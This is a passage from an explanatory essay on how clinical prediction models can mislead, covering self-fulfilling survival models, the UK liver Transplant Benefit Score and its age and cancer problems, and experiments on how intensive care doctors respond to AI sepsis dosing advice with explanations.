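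Suppose doctors did treat patients over 85 less intensively, and more of them died as a result. A doctor who saw the curve would probably find it plausible, because doctors expect very old patients to be at high risk. In the pneumonia project, this would do little harm, since high-risk patients would go to hospital. But if a hospital reserved intensive care for patients with good prospects, it would deny that care to very old patients partly because earlier doctors had undertreated others of the same age.

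People can also believe a surprising pattern. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of more than 17 million British adults in which smokers had a lower rate of death from COVID-19 after adjustment for factors that included respiratory diseases. Smoking can cause these diseases, so the adjustment may have hidden part of its harm. The researchers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but policymakers at first took it as evidence that smoking protects people. France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

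Larger models are harder to check. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three example patients, they showed the six terms that raised the predicted risk the most. An error like the one for asthma would not appear in such a list, because it lowers the predicted risk.

### Only hospital patients

Correcting the asthma term does not make the pneumonia model suitable for choosing between home and hospital. The original models predicted deaths among hospital patients (*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Van Geloven and colleagues point out that anyone who uses such a model to send patients home assumes that a low risk in hospital means a low risk at home. That assumption could be wrong for any patient whom hospital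 treatment saves, with or without asthma. The doctor needs to know the patient's risk at home. This is a prediction under a stated treatment, like those the knowledge bank for leukaemia makes.

Other models have the same gap. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 explicitly aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

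QRISK3, a British model that doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers ignored statins that people in the data started taking during follow-up. Someone's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar people later took statins, and a risk that is low for that reason would not justify withholding them.

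### A correct explanation that supports a harmful policy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows.

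The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, because these tumours are more aggressive. But they also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

In this illustrative example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not affect survival in the slow-growing group, but it doubles six-month survival in the fast-growing group from 20% to 40%.

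| Policy | Alive, slow tumours | Alive, fast tumours | Alive in total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 110 of 200 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90 of 200 | 0.75 |

The new policy halves survival in the fast group, but the model's AUC rises. With a single yes-or-no input, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast ones:

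Before: (70/110 + 60/90) / 2 = 0.65

After: (70/90 + 80/110) / 2 = 0.75

The model ranks patients better because the policy has made the two groups' outcomes more different.

An explanation would not have prevented this. Average predicted survival under the old policy is 55%, so a patient with a fast-growing tumour gets an attribution of −15 percentage points for tumour growth. This attribution correctly describes the model and matches what oncologists know about aggressive tumours. If the centre's rule is to avoid burdening patients who will soon die, the explanation seems to justify withholding radiotherapy.

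If the centre retrains the model on patients treated under the new policy, predicted survival for the fast group falls to 20%, the average falls to 45%, and the attribution becomes −25 points. The reason for withholding treatment looks stronger, although the tumours are the same.

An explanation of the treatment effect would support the opposite policy. Radiotherapy raises survival by 20 points in the fast group and by zero in the slow group, an average of 10, so fast growth gets an attribution of +10 points. But the centre's model does not estimate the treatment effect. An oncologist who knows that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiation could still object to the policy, but the explanation of predicted survival would give them no reason to.

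Doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention that doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct.

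Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Doctors usually can't tell from a patient's record which happened, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

### When a rising AUC is a bad sign

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group of patients if the policy based on it gives them worse outcomes than the old policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. Their main result is that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling.

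They prove this for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, such as fast tumour growth. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold, so one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same.

Suppose doctors reserve treatment for patients with good predicted survival, as in the radiotherapy example. If the treatment never lowers survival in either group, the AUC can't fall. For example, if doctors previously treated everyone, only the group with the worse prognosis loses treatment. Its survival falls or stays the same, so the survival gap between the groups can't shrink. The policy harms that group if the treatment had helped it.

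The result holds however accurate the model was before it was introduced, so even excellent results at other hospitals can't rule out this kind of harm.

A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on the old policy and the new rule:

| Old policy | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
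| Treat no one | Treat those with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

A good policy can also lower the AUC, as in the radiotherapy example. Suppose the centre had treated nobody before and now uses the model to select high-risk patients for radiotherapy. Survival in the fast group rises from 20% to 40%, while the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.65. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their AUC dropped would end this policy, even though 20 more patients in every 200 survive because of it.

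Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the change in AUC for many assumed combinations of treatment effects and patient groups. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some had AUC increases of more than 0.1. Because the values were assumed, the results show that the problem is possible under ordinary conditions, but not how often it happens in hospitals.

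The assumptions are also restrictive, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a hospital introduces a model, and most models have many inputs. The researchers leave these cases to future work. They recommend the table only for judging whether a model introduced without proper testing has already done harm.

### What calibration can reveal

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but after the change, only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. For a group with feature x, let π₀(x) and π₁(x) be 1 if doctors treat the group under the old and new policy respectively, and 0 if they don't. Then

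change in survival = [ π₁(x) − π₀(x) ] × treatment effect(x)

For the fast group, this product is (0 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.20. A model that was calibrated before the change stays calibrated only if the product is zero in every group, meaning that either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on its survival. The researchers conclude that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions.

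This conclusion is too strong if patients care about more than the predicted outcome. Suppose the centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, and the model would still have been calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them, which was the centre's reason for wanting a new policy.

Good calibration can also hide harm after a model is updated. If the centre sees that the model overestimates survival in the fast group, it may retrain the model. The new model predicts 20% survival, which is correct as long as nobody in that group receives radiotherapy. Its calibration and AUC now look good, but the centre continues to withhold an effective treatment.

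Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a similar hypothetical example with ECMO. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO later became safer for these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

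### Remedies and recent extensions

Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. With that monitoring, the medical centre would have seen survival halve in the fast group. But comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced can mislead if other treatments or patients' general health changed at the same time, so the researchers prefer cluster randomised trials. For new models, they recommend predicting outcomes under each treatment option.

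Balcarcel and colleagues, who include van Amsterdam, mostly agree. They add that trials can take years, and a model may be out of date by the time they finish. They also suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's advice. If doctors usually follow it and the model seems to overestimate risk, their treatment may have prevented the predicted harm. But a model that was too pessimistic would produce the same result, so the hospital would still need a comparison group.

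Researchers outside medicine study the same problem as "performative prediction". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest and thereby causes the default it predicted. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that intervenes in a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions affect outcomes. A hospital could repeat the test as part of its monitoring. But the test would not show whether patients were better off, since the answer would be "yes" whether using the model had saved the 20 patients or led to their deaths.

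*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using data on patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. These steps could slow the cycle in the ECMO example, but doctors probably make such exceptions for patients who seem stronger than their records suggest. Their survival would make the treatment look more effective than it is. If the hospital enforced its 10% limit strictly, there would be no exceptions to learn from.

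*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery. It uses experts' judgements of what would have happened if doctors had made a different treatment decision. These judgements can fill gaps in the records, but they may reflect the same pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

The medical centre in the radiotherapy example has to treat fewer people anyway, so it could get better evidence by temporarily choosing at random who receives radiotherapy and comparing survival separately for patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. By a standard power calculation, about 80 treated and 80 untreated patients with fast-growing tumours would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 20% survival.

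## Liver transplantation in the UK: a published survival score that allocates organs

The medical centre in the radiotherapy example ranked patients by how long they were likely to live, but for many donated livers, the UK ranks patients by how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant than without one. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced this system in March 2018. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

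Before 2018, the local transplant centre usually got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Most centres judged how sick patients were by UKELD, a measure of liver disease based on blood tests. Under the new system, surgeons can decline a liver offered to a named patient, but they can't give it to another patient of their choice.

The score doesn't determine every allocation. Super-urgent patients come first, and the computer randomly reserves one in ten of the remaining livers for people with rarer conditions, who are ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a transplant centre, which chooses the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports about 6,600 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, about 2,400 of them in patients selected using the score.

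### How the score works

The score uses four survival models. Two predict survival on the waiting list, one for patients with liver cancer and one for patients without it, and two predict survival after a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's launch slides, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, report that the waiting-list models used 3,859 registrations of patients without cancer and 660 of patients with it, all from 2012 or earlier, and that the post-transplant models used 2,495 and 430 transplants.

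Each waiting-list model starts with a survival curve S₀(t) for a reference patient. In the original model for patients without cancer, this was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease and specified blood results. If another patient's rate of death is r times his, that patient's predicted survival without a transplant is

S_W(t | x) = S₀(t)^r

Suppose the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year. A patient with twice his death rate has a 64% chance (0.80²).

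Survival after a transplant, S_T(t | x, d), also depends on the donor's data d, such as age and cause of death. The score is the area between the two curves over five years, or 1,826 days:

Score = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ [ S_T(t | x, d) − S_W(t | x) ] dt

A score of 700 means an average gain of 700 days within five years. Zhang and colleagues used the same measure, in months, for surgery in head and neck cancer. The original version of the liver score used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The policy in force since October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor.

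The score is therefore an estimate of a treatment effect, and it needs the same assumptions as the estimates in earlier sections. Survival without a transplant is especially hard to estimate because livers historically went to the sickest patients. Suppose ten patients join a waiting list. Without a transplant, four would die in month 6 and the other six would survive the year. Doctors recognise the four and transplant three of them in month 3. The fourth dies in month 6, when seven patients are still waiting, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival without a transplant is 6/7, or 86%, while the true figure is 60%. A model with good data on how ill each patient was can correct much of this error, but not the part caused by signs of illness that doctors saw and didn't record.

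The score also compares the offered liver with no transplant, whereas a surgeon who is offered a mediocre liver has to compare it with a better one that might come later. Many patients can realistically hope for one, since 61% of those who joined the list in 2023/24 had a transplant within a year. A high score is therefore a reason to offer the patient a liver, but it doesn't show that she should accept this one.

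### An older and a younger patient

Researchers modelled scores for 1,808 people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, using their ages and blood results together with representative synthetic data. The older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups. The median predictions were very different:

| Predicted days alive within five years | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
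|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| *Difference* | *1,336* | *712* |

If a 65-year-old man and a 35-year-old woman had these predictions, he would score 1,336 and she would score 712, so he would get the liver. Of the 624-day difference, 598 days arise because the model predicts that she would live longer than he would without a transplant, and only 26 come from the predictions of survival after a transplant.

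She cannot overtake him because of the five-year limit. The model predicts that she would live 861 of the 1,826 days without a transplant, so a transplant could add at most 965. Even if it guaranteed her survival for five years, she would still be 371 points behind.

Most of her benefit would come later. Suppose that 85% of patients like either of them are alive five years after a transplant, and that these survivors live another 10 years if they are like him and another 25 if they are like her. Without a transplant, suppose that nobody like him is alive after five years, while 15% of patients like her are alive and live two more years. The total gains are then

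Him: 3.7 + 0.85 × 10 ≈ 12 years

Her: 1.9 + 0.85 × 25 − 0.15 × 2 ≈ 23 years

The developers said they set the limit because they had no readily available data on longer follow-up. A patient group had objected in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote both in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

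There is still a case for treating him first. He will probably die within a year without this liver, whereas she may live long enough to receive another, in which case both would be saved. But this depends on her being offered a liver in time, and sicker or older patients who may rank above her keep joining the list. In the Scottish data, older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely even when their disease was too mild to qualify for the list (a UKELD below 49), while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

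TechInformed, citing the BBC, reported that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The gap has since grown to more than 150 days or more than 200 days; the article gives both figures.

Narayanan and colleagues observe that predicted survival after a transplant is about 4.5 of the five years for most groups, so the score mainly measures how soon a patient would die without one. NHS Blood and Transplant's simulations had already pointed to this before the launch. They covered 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013:

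| Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| Patient with the shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Patient with the longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Patient with the largest benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit prevented no more deaths than ranking by need alone, and it added only 1.4% more patient-years.

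### Cancer that seemed to lengthen life

The waiting-list models predicted longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for a similar patient without it, as Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. This made a transplant look less urgent for patients with cancer, so they rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

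Nobody could have found this fault by reading a coefficient for cancer, because patients with and without cancer had separate models and neither model included one. The models' reference patients also differed. The one with cancer was six years older, and his level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was about a third of the other man's. Someone had to enter the same patient into both models to see the fault. Narayanan and colleagues compare the case with the asthma pattern in pneumonia and suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways.

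Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a reply to the criticism in the *Lancet*. According to a reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the defence is that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify a low priority for some patients with cancer, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen predicted survival on the waiting list.

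Another weakness, described in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), is that the height of the reference curves depended on which year of registration the statisticians chose as the baseline, with no consistent trend. The score uses predictions for all five years, but the models had very few recorded deaths after the second year because most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list by then.

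The statisticians simulated 14 versions of the score on patients from 2018/19. They recommended a version that replaced the unstable reference curves with new curves based on published survival figures.

| Simulated result | Original score | Recommended score |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill | 49 | 48 |
| Livers offered first to a patient with cancer | 26 (5%) | 82 (15%) |
| Patient-years | 4,086 | 3,886 |

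People with liver cancer made up 21% of the list. The statisticians rejected four versions that gave them the first offer of fewer than 10% of livers, and two that gave them more than their share of the list. They estimated that the recommended version would produce 200 fewer patient-years than the original. The revision corrected an implausible prediction, but it also reflected a judgement about what share of livers patients with cancer should get.

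The score probably made it harder for younger adults to get a liver. Adults under 50 received 156 livers in the real allocation of 2018/19 and 131 in the simulation of the recommended score. For people aged 60 or over, the number rose from 213 to 252. The statisticians attributed this shift to the higher priority for patients with cancer, who tend to be older.

The revised score took effect on 4 October 2022. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant also set the contribution of being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, after a discussion in its monitoring committee. Caruana and colleagues had proposed the same kind of correction for the asthma term.

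### Results since 2018

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that fewer patients died on the waiting list in the first two years of NHS Blood and Transplant's scheme, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

The longer-term results are less clear. In the years before the launch, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant has recorded yearly figures between 6% and 12%. The pandemic disrupted transplants in some of these years, so the score may have had little effect on the worst figures.

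Even the early improvement doesn't show that the score saved lives. The UK began sharing these livers nationally on the day it introduced the score, and there was no comparison group. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or a better measure of need, explains the fall in deaths. A trial could have separated these effects by sharing all livers nationally and randomly choosing whether to rank patients for each liver by the score or by UKELD.

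### Who found the faults

The scheme's monitoring committee seems to have been the first to notice the problem with cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records the committee's concern about the number of offers to patients with liver cancer. The committee could see this by counting offers, without studying the formula. The score did not change until October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. Attia and colleagues published their criticism five months later, in March 2023.

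In 2015, the patient group predicted the problem with age from the score's definition alone. The Scottish researchers measured the size of the problem in 2024, six years after the launch. They could do this because they could calculate the score themselves for as many patients as they wanted. That is an advantage over a secret model, but it only helped once researchers ran the calculations.

Patients could not easily find or understand the formula. The current allocation policy lists the inputs without their coefficients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations complained that the weight of each input was unclear and asked for a peer review of the calculation.

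Narayanan and colleagues retell a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023 about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She discovered by accident that a score would determine her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She then found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had co-written the criticism of the cancer predictions. With it, she could see how strongly the score favoured older patients.

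She would not have learned this from a single score, and a surgeon would not have noticed the problem with cancer from one either. The launch slides gave example scores of 764 for a patient with liver cancer, 690 for one with primary biliary cholangitis and 304 for one with primary sclerosing cholangitis (both bile duct diseases). The patient with cancer had the highest score, so a surgeon who saw these examples would hardly have guessed that patients with cancer would rarely get an offer.

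A feature attribution would have given doctors some help in checking the effect of age. For the 35-year-old woman, it would show that her age lowered her score by several hundred days. Separate attributions for the two survival curves would show that almost all of this came from her predicted survival without a transplant. Her doctor could then ask whether that prediction was right. But no attribution could show any years she might gain beyond the first five, because the score doesn't count them.

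### Model error and choice of goal

A prediction is wrong if it doesn't match what happens to patients. The cancer models were wrong if adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient doesn't lengthen life, and better data could show whether it does. But people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about who should get the liver, because they may have different goals for allocation.

The low scores of younger patients may involve both. In the Scottish data, predicted survival without a transplant was 861 days for the younger group and 263 for the older one, despite equally severe disease. In 2018/19, 3% of adults under 50 on the list died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 7% of people aged 60 or over. Age therefore probably matters, but these figures can't confirm a threefold difference in survival, especially since transplants removed about half of the older patients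 from the list. American and Eurotransplant allocation rules do not prioritise patients by age.

Even if both predictions are correct, the 65-year-old man ranks above the 35-year-old woman because of the five-year limit. Whether this is a fault depends on the scheme's purpose. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme aims to gain more life-years from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The limit makes the score a poor measure of life-years, but it is easier to defend as a way to prevent deaths on the list.

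A longer limit would move livers from older patients to younger ones, and it would require predictions for decades in which treatment will change. Someone would also have to decide whether a year of life in 2050 should count as much as a year that starts tomorrow. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, or adjusting the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. They prefer either of these to removing age from the inputs.

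The patient organisations also want the score to include quality of life. One of their members, who had a transplant at 39, waited more than three years and became too ill to work. Another itched so badly that sleep was almost impossible. Such patients can suffer badly without being at high risk of death, so even a perfectly accurate survival model would give them a low score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients found the priority for older people unfair partly because younger patients were often born with their disease, while older ones more often had diseases linked to drinking or other habits. Survival data cannot determine how much either consideration should count.

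NHS Blood and Transplant formally reviewed the scheme for much of 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced two webinars in September at which patients could comment on the draft recommendations. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) was still evaluating and implementing changes from the review. In July 2026, its public page still described a scheme that ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

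## Sepsis: explained dosing advice tested on intensive care doctors

The Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients before a surgeon hears about the liver, but in intensive care a doctor can correct a model's advice before it affects the patient. Researchers have tested how well doctors do this with advice on treating sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ damage. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs receive too little blood. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can strain the heart. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and doctors differ widely in what they give.

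### From predicting death to choosing a dose

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The system looks for the doses that would give the patient the best chance of being alive after 90 days, whereas a survival model would estimate the patient's chance of dying under usual care.

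Other sepsis models forecast the treatment itself. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early one that predicted how much fluid patients would need on their second day in intensive care, with an accuracy of 77.8%. If "need" means the amount doctors gave, the model can be accurate even when doctors give too much.

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding a sequence of actions that leads to the best final result. Its developers took the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston and divided them into four-hour blocks. They sorted patients' condition in each block into 750 groups, called states, and the doses into 25 combinations. Survival counts as +100 and death as −100. In a simplified form, the value of giving dose a in state s is

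Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients in state s who moved to state s′ after dose a, and V(s′) is the value of state s′ if the best doses follow. Suppose a patient can become stable (value 80) or worse (value −20). If 70% of similar patients became stable after a large amount of fluid, that dose has a value of 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 20 = 50. If 80% became stable after less fluid and some vasopressor, that combination has a value of 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = 60, so the system recommends it.

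The difference of 10 is an estimated treatment effect, and it is valid only if doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices in any of the four-hour blocks. The estimate also requires enough data. The 750 states and 25 doses make 18,750 combinations. The training records contain at most about 13 blocks for each combination on average, and unusual doses must have far fewer.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the system on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. They estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the system's. If these values depended only on survival, they would correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. That would be an extraordinary gain, since the developers note that attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

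They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. This could be true even if the doses made no difference. Suppose 5% of 800 mildly ill patients and 40% of 200 severely ill patients die, whatever dose they receive. Doctors give the recommended dose to 600 of the mildly ill and 50 of the severely ill, whose blood pressure is harder to control. Then 50 of the 650 patients who receive the recommended dose die (8%), compared with 70 of the other 350 (20%).

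The developers call the recommendations "clinically interpretable" because they relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements. But low blood pressure is an equally sensible reason to give more fluid or more vasopressor, so knowing that a recommendation relied on it doesn't show which treatment is better. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units. Its stated aim is to confirm that the software runs reliably, which is much easier to establish than whether patients benefit.

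### Eighty-six doctors and a list of five features

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), a group that includes several of the system's developers, tested whether an explanation changes what doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each saw 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose each patient's doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

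Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation. The table compares the doses doctors chose in these three conditions with those chosen for the same patients by doctors who saw only the data.

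| Additional information | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation did not increase the advice's influence.

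The figures probably overstate that influence. They are absolute differences, so 50 ml more and 50 ml less both count as 50. Two groups of doctors with identical information would also differ on this measure, because doctors vary so much.

The explanation may have had so little effect partly because of how the researchers built it. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to the state whose average values are closest to the patient's own, and the explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to that average. Suppose a woman's sodium and temperature almost exactly match the average for her state, but her kidneys work much worse than those of other patients in that state. The list would include sodium and temperature but omit kidney function, which is the best reason to doubt that the state's usual dose suits her.

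Such a list shows what makes a patient typical of a state, but the doctor has to choose a dose, and the list doesn't show why one dose is better than another in that state. Several participants said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible reasons for the dose.

After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice, and general attitudes to AI did not predict who followed it.

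Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of using doctors' own ratings to evaluate explanations. This is sensible, since a hospital could otherwise buy a system because its doctors liked explanations that had no effect on them. But the lack of correlation doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. A doctor who rejected the advice might still have rated the explanation highly because it revealed a reason to reject it.

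### Why a change in dose does not measure quality

A doctor who plans to give 100 ml of fluid per hour sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 190 ml. The advice has improved the decision if 250 ml would have been best for this patient, but made it worse if 50 ml would have been best.

An average over many patients can hide the benefit of even a very good explanation. Suppose half of a system's recommendations are good and half are bad. Without explanations, doctors move their dose 90 ml towards every recommendation. With explanations, they recognise the good recommendations, move 180 ml towards those and ignore the rest. The average change is 90 ml in both cases, although the explanations have made the decisions much better. The average would also be 90 ml if explanations led doctors to move 180 ml towards the bad recommendations and ignore the good ones.

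The similar results of 90 ml and 85 ml therefore show that the explanations didn't make the advice more persuasive overall, but not whether the explanations helped doctors choose which advice to follow. To find out, researchers need a standard of good treatment, which is hard to define when nobody knows the right dose. They can use advice so extreme that almost any specialist would call it dangerous, or ask a panel of experts to rate the possible treatments.

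### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same group gave doctors extreme advice in a simulated intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the doctors looked, but for only 19 of them, because the eye-tracking glasses did not work properly for the others.

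Each doctor examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed doses before and after seeing advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves but told the doctors it came from an AI system that had done well on past records. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

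The doctors then had to say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. On the stricter count, doctors would have let about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

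These errors were meant to be obvious, so doctors would probably catch fewer borderline ones. Even so, the nurse, who was following a script, persuaded two junior doctors to accept unsafe advice they had first rejected.

Doctors can also reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured influence on a scale from 0 (the doctor ignores the advice) to 1 (the doctor adopts it):

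influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor who plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 would choose 0.11 after a safe recommendation of 0.15, and 0.18 after an unsafe recommendation of 0.50. The influence is 0.2 both times, but the unsafe advice moves the dose eight times as far. In the simulation, the average change in vasopressor dose was 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice, but influence did not differ significantly. A doctor who stops a dangerous dose may therefore still give more than planned.

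The screen showed four explanations at once. One described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. The third listed the five most important features, and the fourth listed the three most influential past cases. The first two compare outcomes under different doses, so they at least address the doctor's question, unlike feature lists such as those in the earlier experiment.

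Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but most of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. The average for an explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. A clearer increase might be expected if explanations help doctors detect errors. Doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often either, which suggests that they recognised the danger from what they already knew about the patient.

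Nagendran and colleagues say that these results call into question using explanations to protect against bad advice. The evidence for this is weak, because a study of only 19 doctors could easily have missed a real increase in attention. Measuring attention also doesn't establish whether a doctor understood an explanation or whether it helped.

The design also gave the explanations little chance to expose an error. For each patient, the researchers used the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe advice, so an explanation could reveal that the advice had changed only if the doctor noticed a mismatch with the recommended dose. No group saw the advice without explanations, so the study can't show whether doctors would have stopped more or fewer than 83% of the unsafe recommendations without them.

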